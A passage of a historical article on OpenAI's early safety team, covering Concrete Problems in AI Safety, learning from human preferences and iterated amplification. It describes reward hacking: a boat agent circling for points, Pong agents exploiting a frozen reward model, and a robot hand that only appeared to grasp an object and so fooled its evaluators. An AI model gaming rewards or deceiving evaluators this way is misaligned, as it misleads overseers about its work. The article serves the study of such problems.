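# Debate, iterated amplification and safe reinforcement learning on OpenAI's early safety team

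## OpenAI's safety team, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, a small group of researchers at OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, worked on how to get AI systems to behave as people want. They wrote two kinds of papers. Some propose ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and draw on thought experiments and complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require. Others report experiments on the learning systems of the time, such as video-game players, simulated robots and language models. Several people wrote papers of both kinds, so the work can be seen as either one research programme or two.

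### The laboratory

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and $1 billion in commitments from donors. The founders wanted there to be a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everybody ahead of its own interest before human-level AI came within reach. They said little about safety, and one of their few phrases on the subject is missing from OpenAI's present page. Conn (2015) reproduced the original text in *OpenAI Announced* on the day it came out, including the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The present page has only "as possible".

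The early laboratory had no products or revenue. According to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, its staff then thought that progress depended more on key ideas from top researchers than on supercomputers. OpenAI's *Team update* of January 2017 gives a headcount of 45. The laboratory had grown to around 100 people across capabilities, safety and policy by March 2019, when it moved most of them into a "capped-profit" company (one that limits what investors can earn) to raise billions for computing (OpenAI, 2019).

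The best early account of safety work at OpenAI is Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview Amodei gave a year after joining in the summer of 2016. He said that a large fraction of his colleagues thought in terms of eventually building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Most of them considered safety worth thinking about, but many doubted that anyone could do anything useful about it yet. Amodei and his collaborators had just published a paper on learning from human preferences, partly to show that concrete work was possible. Some colleagues now saw what safety research might look like, while others saw ordinary machine learning and asked what it had to do with AGI. Amodei granted that the doubters might be right, but said he would be content even so, because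 in that case nobody could have started on safety earlier.

### The problems in plain terms

Much of the team's work starts from reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Take the video game Pong. The program begins by moving its paddle at random. It receives +1 when it scores a point and −1 when its opponent does, and training makes the moves that tend to lead to a +1 more likely. In symbols, at each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Training searches for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total

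$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

as large as possible, where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward in Pong is easy to write down because the game keeps score. For most things people want done, nobody keeps score.

Self-play trains an agent by having it compete against copies of itself. A chess program trained this way always faces an opponent of about its own strength and needs no record of human games. Because one side's win is the other's loss, a single network can learn from both sides of each game.

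A reward can be clear and still be the wrong one. Amodei gave Wiblin the example of a boat-racing game in which the player is supposed to finish the course as fast as possible but earns points by hitting targets on the way. A small lagoon beside the course is full of targets, so the highest-scoring strategy is to circle there and never finish the race. This is a failure of alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what the people it serves want. The boat's failure is obvious on screen, but alignment also covers work that people cannot easily check. Geoffrey Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, the slides for a talk he gave while working there, set a demanding version of the goal, which was that systems should reliably do what humans want "even if we understood all the consequences". He added that nobody can see all those consequences, and that nobody can train a system by letting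 it build an AGI repeatedly to find out what happens.

Even with the right reward, an agent can cause harm while it learns. Suppose a robot is learning to carry trays through a busy kitchen, with a large penalty for knocking people over. If it learns purely by trial and error, it has to knock a few people over before the penalty has any effect. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm during the trials. It is part of safe reinforcement learning, the study of RL agents that avoid specified harms while they learn and act.

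Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when direct human evaluation is too costly or too difficult. If a model delivers a 50,000-line program to a client who has one afternoon to review it, the client may lack the time to read the code or the skill to understand it. Amodei, who called the problem scalable supervision, described it to Wiblin as a shortage of time, since a person cannot give feedback on every action a system takes and the system may fill in the gaps wrongly. Irving's slides deal with the lack of skill. They include a sketch that plots reward against the AI's strength, in which the reward a human would predict diverges from the actual reward as the AI passes human level. Extra time does little to help a judge who cannot follow the work. Irving proposed having AI systems help with the supervision.

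### Who was on the team

OpenAI announced Amodei's arrival in August 2016. He had a doctorate in physics, had been a lead author on the paper for Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, and came from Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. The announcement mentioned *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he had just written with Paul Christiano and others. OpenAI's January 2017 update lists Christiano, who had trained in learning theory, and Catherine Olsson among the interns who had since joined full-time. Olsson had spent a limited period there the previous summer and built a programming interface for Gym, OpenAI's toolkit for reinforcement-learning experiments. The update also announced Alex Ray, who had built radio encryption for small satellites, and Tom Brown, who had co-founded a start-up. Both later co-wrote safety papers. OpenAI did not give Christiano, Olsson, Ray or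 Brown a safety role when it announced them.

In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that the safety team was "so far, myself and Paul Christiano", with a third person due in a few weeks. Later in the same conversation, he said that three or four people at OpenAI were actively doing technical work on safety. Both numbers can be right, since a person could do safety work without belonging to the team. Brown, for example, had co-written the human-preferences paper a few weeks before, but Amodei did not count him. Amodei did not name the third recruit either. Irving is a reasonable guess, because he had written the debate paper with Amodei and Christiano by the following spring.

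The narrowest definition of the team came in May 2018, when someone introducing "AI safety via debate" on a discussion forum called its authors, Irving, Christiano and Amodei, "the OpenAI safety team". These three may well have been closest to the centre, but the description leaves out many others at OpenAI who wrote about safety in these years. Joshua Achiam and Ray wrote with Amodei on safe exploration. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, wrote with Irving on the need for social scientists. Beth Barnes worked with Christiano on testing debate. Chris Olah, still at Google when Amodei gave his interview, later led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal workings.

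By April 2019 there was more structure to point at. Irving's slides divide safety into four subteams:

- Reflection, which worked on learning what people want by asking them questions, and aimed at answers they would still endorse after thinking it over.
- Clarity, which worked on interpretability.
- Robustness, which asked what can go wrong when the objective is the right one, and whose topics included safe exploration.
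- Foresight, which studied how the performance of neural networks changes as they grow, partly to help predict when AGI might arrive.

The slides don't list any names. Judging by the subjects of their papers, Olah may have worked in Clarity, Achiam and Ray in Robustness, and Barnes and Christiano in Reflection, but a staff list would be stronger evidence. By one employee's later count, Reflection had seven members at the end of 2020.

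It is also less clear who led this work than the short biographies suggest. Amodei reportedly says he led the safety team from 2016 to 2018, before becoming director and then vice president of research. *Dario Amodei*, a biographical note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, says he led "several teams" on long-term safety but gives no dates. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the present company, says Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Taken at face value, these accounts put two people in charge at the same time for at least a year.

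In the question-and-answer thread *AMA*, Christiano remarked that he would probably have moved on sooner if Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. He therefore did not manage it for the whole of 2017 to 2021, and Irving presumably did for some of that time. This fits Bergal (2019), *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, which introduced him in September 2019 as someone who "works on AI alignment on the safety team", and Filan (2021), which had him "eventually" running the language-model alignment team. Most likely, Amodei was head until 2018, Irving managed the alignment group for a time, and Christiano took over from him. The Foundation's dates make good sense if "led" refers to whose ideas the research followed. Irving's time as manager is inferred from Christiano's remark alone, and somebody who was there could easily correct it.

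The period ended on 29 December 2020, when OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving to start a new project with a handful of colleagues.

### Two strands and three tests

The papers can be sorted into a theoretical strand and an empirical strand, though OpenAI used neither label. The theoretical strand is the work on iterated amplification and debate, whose main claims concern systems stronger than their overseers. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate an expert who answers hard questions by asking copies of that model subquestions. Debate trains two models to argue against each other before a judge, the person or model that decides who won, and rewards each debater only for winning. The empirical strand is the work whose main claims are measured results on existing learning systems.

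The labels depend on a paper's main claim, so a paper that contains data can still be classed as theoretical. For example, an experiment in which people debate each other belongs to the theoretical strand if its purpose is to find out whether debate could one day be used to supervise stronger machines.

The two strands also cut across the subteams. Irving's account of Reflection begins with a recipe: ask people questions about what is good, train a network to predict their answers, then train agents to score well with that network. (Irving called the network a reward predictor; the later name is reward model.) The human-preferences experiments, which are empirical, follow this recipe. In the same slides, Irving presents amplification and debate as the way to keep it working once people can no longer judge the answers unaided. Safe exploration, also empirical, was part of Robustness.

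Whether the strands belonged together depends on how their papers compare on three tests.

Method is what the authors did: an argument from complexity theory, say, or a training run, or an experiment with human participants.

A paper's subject does not reliably show why the researchers did the work. Amodei spoke to Wiblin about a "magic of empiricism". He thought that long chains of reasoning about future machines easily lose touch with reality, and that work on present machines may not carry over to future ones, so he looked for problems that have both a small version and a large one. A researcher who trains a program on a video game for that reason has the same worry in mind as one who designs a debate between superhuman machines.

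The standard for evaluating this work is what the researchers themselves would have accepted as success or failure. A new training method can miss its target score as soon as a training run finishes, but it is much harder to show that a scheme for supervising machines that nobody has built has failed. Until those machines exist, the researchers have to say what would count as evidence against their scheme.

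### The papers in order

- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three others. A research agenda from just before Amodei's move to OpenAI, and earlier than the split between the strands.
- June 2017: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Brown, Amodei and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Empirical.
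- May 2018: *AI Safety via Debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Theoretical.
- October 2018: *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, on iterated amplification. Theoretical.
- February 2019: *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell. Theoretical.
- September 2019: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, among them Christiano, Irving and Amodei. Empirical.
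- November 2019: *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, published with a set of test environments called Safety Gym. Empirical.
- 2020: write-ups by Barnes and Christiano of their attempts to make debate work with human debaters. Theoretical, by the rule above.

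## Concrete Problems and learning from human preferences

Both strands draw on a research agenda from June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which covers how machine learning systems come to cause accidents and which parts of the problem researchers could start experimenting on immediately. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Christiano was at Berkeley. John Schulman was the only author who gave OpenAI as his affiliation, though Christiano had already done some of his share of the work there. OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), credits Google Brain researchers with leading the work.

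### Five kinds of accident

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system does something harmful that nobody intended. Deliberate misuse and attacks by outsiders are separate topics.

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. The objective may be right but too expensive to check often. Or the objective may be fine and the system may do harm anyway, because it is still learning or has learned from poor data. They arrived at five problems, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate each of them:

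- Avoiding negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room. If its only reward is for moving a box, it has no reason to spare the vase, and no designer can list everything worth sparing.
- Avoiding reward hacking. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes.
- Scalable oversight. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones. It could ask the people in the office about every object, but then they might as well clean up themselves.
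- Safe exploration. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift. Cleaning materials that worked on a factory floor may do damage in an office, and a robot that has never met a pet may try to wash it with soap. It ought to notice that its training did not cover the situation.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, scalable oversight from an expensive one, and the remaining two from the learning process.

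Concrete Problems reports no experimental results. For each problem, it reviews earlier research, suggests approaches, which it describes as rough, and proposes small experiments. An obvious way to prevent side effects, for example, is to penalise a robot for any change to its surroundings, but the robot would then also try to stop other people from changing them. A designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is a poor choice for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. The proposed experiment puts an agent in a simple room where it has to move a block past many vases. The vases are in new positions each time, and the agent isn't told to avoid them.

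### Scalable oversight beside safe exploration

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) covered scalable oversight and safe exploration in neighbouring sections. The team's theoretical work later focused on scalable oversight, and some of its empirical work focused on safe exploration.

The section on scalable oversight considers a cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting its work. Training requires too many evaluations for the user to inspect every result that closely, so the designer relies on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides dirt under the rug does well on these signals but badly on the real objective.

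Amodei and colleagues suggested studying this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an idea they took largely from an informal essay by one of them. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The simplest approach ignores the episodes without a visible reward, but this makes learning very slow. The challenge is to use those episodes too, for instance by training a model to predict the missing rewards or by letting the agent choose when to ask for the reward. They proposed starting with simple balancing tasks, with the reward shown in a random 10% of episodes, then moving to Atari video games, and eventually to tasks where a person supplies the rewards.

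Two other passages resemble the team's later proposals. One is about hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent delegates parts of a task to sub-agents, which delegate to further sub-agents. Iterated amplification also divides a hard task among helpers. The other, in the section on reward hacking, is about making the reward function an agent that searches for cases where the main system claims a high reward but a human would give a low one. Debate also has one system look for faults in another. Both passages are only sketches, so hindsight may exaggerate the resemblance.

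Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems, and most of their section surveys existing ideas. The usual remedy at the time was to hard-code ways to avoid known dangers. A robot helicopter, for example, could have a fixed routine that takes over whenever it flies too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Other options were to penalise risky strategies as well as low average reward, to learn from demonstrations, to do the dangerous learning in a simulator, or to let the agent explore only where it can recover from any mistake. Some researchers had measured safety separately from performance and put a constraint on safety, an approach OpenAI later used in its work on constrained reinforcement learning. They end the section by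 asking for a broad set of test environments with different kinds of pitfalls, and Safety Gym was a later response to that kind of request.

The two problems also overlap directly. One way to explore safely is to have a person approve each risky action, but a learning agent may act too often or too quickly for anyone to check. *Concrete Problems* says that safe exploration then "runs into the scalable oversight problem". The agent would have to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about.

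### Present accidents and distant risks

Much of the public argument about AI accidents in 2016 concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought that invoking such scenarios often led to imprecise speculation, and that accidents could be discussed productively without them. They preferred to start from practical problems in modern machine learning and argued that three trends would make these worse: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. Autonomy matters because a system that controls an industrial plant can do damage before anyone intervenes, while a speech recogniser's errors can do only limited harm.

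*Concrete Problems* concludes that small accidents were a concrete threat, both for the harm they do and because they could make the public lose trust in automated systems. The risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge", but the authors thought it prudent to develop an approach to safety that would stay relevant as systems grew more powerful. They expected empirical work on present systems to help with both kinds of accident.

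In an interview that August (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), Amodei explained where the agenda had come from. He had seen speech recognisers that did very well on clean, unaccented American speech and terribly on anything else. He found research on such failures scattered across largely unrelated fields. He had also read Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both warned about machines smarter than people. He found their work thought-provoking, but believed that a machine learning researcher should, for now, stick to the kinds of systems people were actually building. *Concrete Problems* was meant to fall between the scattered research and these warnings.

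Present accidents were probably not the only motive, though. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, describing the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". This suggests that the problems were chosen with later systems in mind. People interested in long-term risk read the agenda the same way. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, considered it relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. Karnofsky (2016), writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, recommended it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks from advanced AI were. Four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation, so he was not a detached reader.

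*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented its agenda as practical. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), matches three of the five problems with real-world cases and looks for aspects of the harm that the original categories leave out.

### The boat race

The boat-racing agent that Amodei described to Wiblin is a real example of reward hacking. Amodei and Jack Clark reported it six months after the agenda, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent played CoastRunners, which OpenAI had included in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

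The agent circled in a lagoon instead of racing, and learned to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, so it had learned well by the measure it was given.

The agenda had listed this mechanism under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once somebody makes it a target. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses. A robot that uses more bleach may ordinarily be cleaning more, but one that tries to maximise its bleach use can pour bleach down the drain. The boat example has proved more memorable, and Laidlaw (2025) still opened his talk with it in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, remarking that people tend to know reward hacking when they see it.

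Clark and Amodei considered several remedies. The agent could imitate human players, since the vast majority of them would try to complete the course. It could work out a common-sense reward from many similar games. Or people could judge its behaviour, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Six months later, members of the same team had results on what a small amount of human feedback could achieve.

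### Learning a reward from choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without giving them a reward function. Three of the authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, were from DeepMind.

Suppose someone wants a robot to scramble an egg. It is hard to express that goal as a function of the robot's sensors, and a rough version could lead to the same problem as in the boat race. A person could demonstrate the task, but this fails for robots whose bodies are very unlike ours. A person could also watch the robot and reward it, but reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead trained a network to predict a person's judgments and used its predictions as the rewards. Others had already tried the basic approach on much simpler tasks, and the paper's contribution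 was to make it work with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks.

Training goes round a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first more or less at random.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person side by side.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program stores the choices and ties and drops the "can't tell" answers.
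4. The reward model learns to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour, so that the totals account for the person's choices.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward, and the agent's new behaviour supplies new clips.

The agent's training, the collection of human comparisons and the fitting of the reward model all run at the same time. Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only what they could see in the clips. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

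### From rewards to probabilities

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips, and $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward that the model predicts when the agent observes $o_t$ and takes action $a_t$. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

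The formula adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, takes the exponential of each total, and divides the first clip's exponential by the sum of the two. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each clip has three steps. (A real clip from the robot experiments had between 15 and 60.) The model predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the first clip, a total of 1.0. For the second it predicts 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, a total of 0. Then

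$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0} + e^{0}} = \frac{2.718}{3.718} \approx 0.73$$

so the model expects the person to choose the first clip about 73% of the time.

The person's answer then corrects the model. The size of the error is the loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \Big( \mu(1) \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

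where the sum runs over all the stored comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu(1)$ is 1 and $\mu(2)$ is 0; for a tie, both are one half. In the example, a choice of the first clip adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss, and a choice of the second adds $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. If the person does choose the second clip, training raises the predicted rewards for what happened there and lowers them for what happened in the first.

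The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding 5 to every reward in both clips would leave it at 0.73, so the comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. The researchers therefore rescaled the predictions to have an average of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on them.

They also assumed a 10% chance that a given answer is random, because people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. In the example, this lowers the probability only slightly, from 0.73 to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.71$. The adjustment makes more difference when the totals are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower total, the loss is about 10 with the plain formula and about 3 with the adjusted one, so a single mistake affects the model much less.

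To decide which pairs of clips to show, the program trained several reward models, usually three, on different random samples of the answers and picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) still lists the choice of questions as an important research challenge. It also describes a 2018 follow-up in which Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent on human demonstrations, then counted every demonstration as better than anything the agent did.

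### Robots and Atari games

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. Christiano and colleagues hid it from the agent and used it afterwards to measure the agent's performance. They considered the agent successful if it came close to the performance of one trained on the true reward. They also compared human answers with synthetic ones from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

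The researchers took care to keep the true reward from leaking to the agent. A year earlier, Concrete Problems had suggested an experiment in which an agent would learn Atari games largely by reading the score off the screen. The researchers blacked out the score. They also withheld the signal that a life or a game had ended, because an agent can learn a good deal about what to avoid from that signal alone.

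The experiments included eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper move forward or keeping a pendulum upright. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight, though training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant. There they were more useful, apparently because people were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this preference helped the agent learn.

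With 1,400 synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward gives credit for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, and so guides the agent earlier. In the NIPS 2017 version, Christiano and colleagues added other possible explanations, such as a difference in the scale of the rewards.

Each human-feedback curve also comes from a single run, while the robot baselines are averages of five runs and the Atari baselines are averages of three. On two of the robot tasks, a member of the research team did the judging because time was short.

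The seven Atari games were harder, and took 5,500 human comparisons each. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic answers were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic answers eventually reached a similar level, but more slowly. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never did, although they improved a lot. Human answers generally worked as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. The researchers attributed the shortfall to mistakes, disagreements between contractors and the uneven pace at which the contractors worked.

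The clear failure was Qbert, where the agent trained with human feedback never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the project, is blunter than the joint paper and says the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. For Breakout, this is hard to reconcile with the joint paper, which describes substantial improvement from synthetic answers and doesn't separately assess the results from human answers.

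In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the true reward. The game gives points for passing other cars, which an agent acting at random rarely manages, so the agent trained on that reward had little to learn from. Human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing a car.

### The backflip

Hiding a known reward is useful for testing, but the method was intended for tasks without one. The researchers taught the hopper to backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. For comparison, the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked but produced a backflip they found much less elegant.

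They also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro car to stay level with the traffic. The car did so much of the time but had trouble when the background changed. In all three cases the researchers judged the comparisons themselves and offered videos as evidence. There was no true reward to measure against, so the backflips count as a success if people who watch the video agree that the robot is doing them.

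The experiments were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing in an Atari run. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience, or about 0.1% according to the paper's abstract in the conference proceedings.

The feedback had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected all of it at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and kept up endless volleys. The reward model had been trained only on early behaviour, so it made errors once the agent started doing new things, and the agent learned to exploit them. Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking. A learned reward can therefore go wrong in the same way as the hand-written one in the boat race, but a person who is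 still watching can correct it. Concrete Problems had listed a reward function trained in advance and then frozen as one possible defence against reward hacking, but had warned that freezing it might create other weaknesses, as it did in Pong.

### The long-term motive

Little of the paper is about the distant future. Its introduction connects the difficulty of specifying goals to concerns about machines whose objectives differ from ours, and cites Bostrom's book on superintelligence, an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems*. In the last paragraph, Christiano and colleagues write that they want learning from human preferences to become no harder than learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems could serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". Almost everything in between is about performance and cost, and an engineer with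 no interest in advanced AI could use all of it. This helps explain why some of Amodei's colleagues took the paper for ordinary machine learning.

OpenAI was more explicit in its own post in June 2017. It presented the method as a step towards safe AI, announced that the two organisations would continue to collaborate on long-term safety, and called the work "representative of the work done by OpenAI's safety team". That description was part of an invitation to apply for jobs, so it may have been partly promotional. Even so, the team chose an experiment with video games and simulated robots as its example of long-term safety research.

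### What the judge can see

The method needs few human judgments, but they have to be good. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that performance is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. In one example, a robot hand that was learning to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. Somebody had to notice that the hand was empty and understand what the evaluators were missing before the team could fix the problem, which it did by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

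The joint paper's appendix has a less dramatic example. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, meaning strong twisting forces at the joints. People can't see torque in a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. That was a fair choice for an experiment about learning from what people see, but large torques would still wear out the joints of a real robot.

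The paper's stated aim was to solve tasks where people can recognise good behaviour even if they cannot demonstrate it. This is an advance on imitation, since nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip. But it leaves out tasks where people cannot recognise good behaviour either. If a client who could not check the code compared 50,000-line programs, the reward model would learn what looks good to the client, and the agent would learn to write programs that look good to the client. More comparisons would not fix this, because they would only make the model better at predicting the client's preferences. The same problem can arise with text, to which the team later applied the method.

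The agenda's ideal was the judgment of a user who had spent hours inspecting the work. Learning from preferences reduces the number of judgments the agent needs, but it does not improve a judgment that a person makes in three seconds, or one that would still be wrong after three hours. Iterated amplification and debate both try to improve the judgments by giving the person help from AI systems. In a debate about the robot hand, a second model would be rewarded for pointing out the gap between the fingers and the object.

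## Iterated amplification

Christiano had been working on ways to help the judge since before he joined OpenAI. His main proposal was iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has copies of that model as helpers. As the model improves, the person gets better help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the method and reported the first experiments with it. By then Christiano had been writing about the underlying ideas on his blog for almost four years.

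### From approval to amplification

In December 2014, Christiano described an AI that takes whichever action it expects its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. He called such agents approval-directed and thought they would fail more gently than agents with goals. A careless overseer would get a lazy assistant, but an agent given the wrong goal might work against its designer. However, an approval-directed agent's decisions can only be as good as its overseer's judgment. At chess, it would play the moves that look good to the overseer, who may be a weak player. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthening both together.

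That raised the question of what a much stronger overseer would be, and in January 2016 Christiano proposed a definition. In it, Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym. Nobody could build it, because it requires an endless supply of copies, but it precisely defines what a person would conclude with unlimited help. Christiano thought the definition had plenty of problems but knew of nothing better.

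Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) broke the ideal into steps. The problem is to build a better policy $A^+$ by using a policy $A$ as often as necessary. Suppose $A$ is a question-answering system that can't correctly answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds can ask it how people measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble. Together, the person and $A$ produce an answer that $A$ could not have produced alone.

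He also proposed a way to measure progress. A policy is reachable if repeated amplification can get to it from a policy that does nothing. An obstruction is a division of all policies into a weaker and a stronger group, such that no amplification of a policy in the weaker group matches one in the stronger group. As an example, he imagined that his brain held a random rule assigning 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and that the only way to learn a string's value was to read it to him at one bit per second. If the whole procedure lasts $N$ seconds, he never hears a string longer than $N$ bits, so no number of helpers can find the value of a longer one.

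In 2016, Christiano did not recommend any of this work to machine learning researchers. He thought capability amplification looked less tractable than the other problems he had outlined and would suit people with a philosophical focus. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on risks from technology, supported the work. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $50,000 to Christiano as a PhD student at Berkeley.

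He still had large ambitions for the method. In slides from that January, Christiano (2017) wrote that he wanted aligned versions of whatever AI systems work. If the aligned version is worse than the ordinary one, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which someone else wrote and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the aim as building arbitrarily powerful assistants that can compete with unaligned systems and only try to help their operators.

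### A person and several copies

The 2018 paper is about tasks that lack a good training signal because people can neither demonstrate them nor reliably judge the results. One example is designing a city's transit system. The city could build the system and see how it works, but the feedback would take years. Christiano and his co-authors called such tasks "beyond human scale".

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states two assumptions that iterated amplification makes about people: that a person can break a given piece of a large task into smaller components, and that a person can do the smallest pieces unaided. Someone defending a computer network, for instance, could divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways of combining the two. The smallest pieces would be questions such as whether one line of a log file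 looks suspicious.

In iterated amplification, a human expert $H$ and several copies of the model in training, $X$, work on a question together. $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ denotes this combination, and $X$ learns from it as it would ordinarily learn from $H$ alone.

Human time is expensive, so a further network, $H'$, learns to predict what $H$ would do. Four processes run in parallel:

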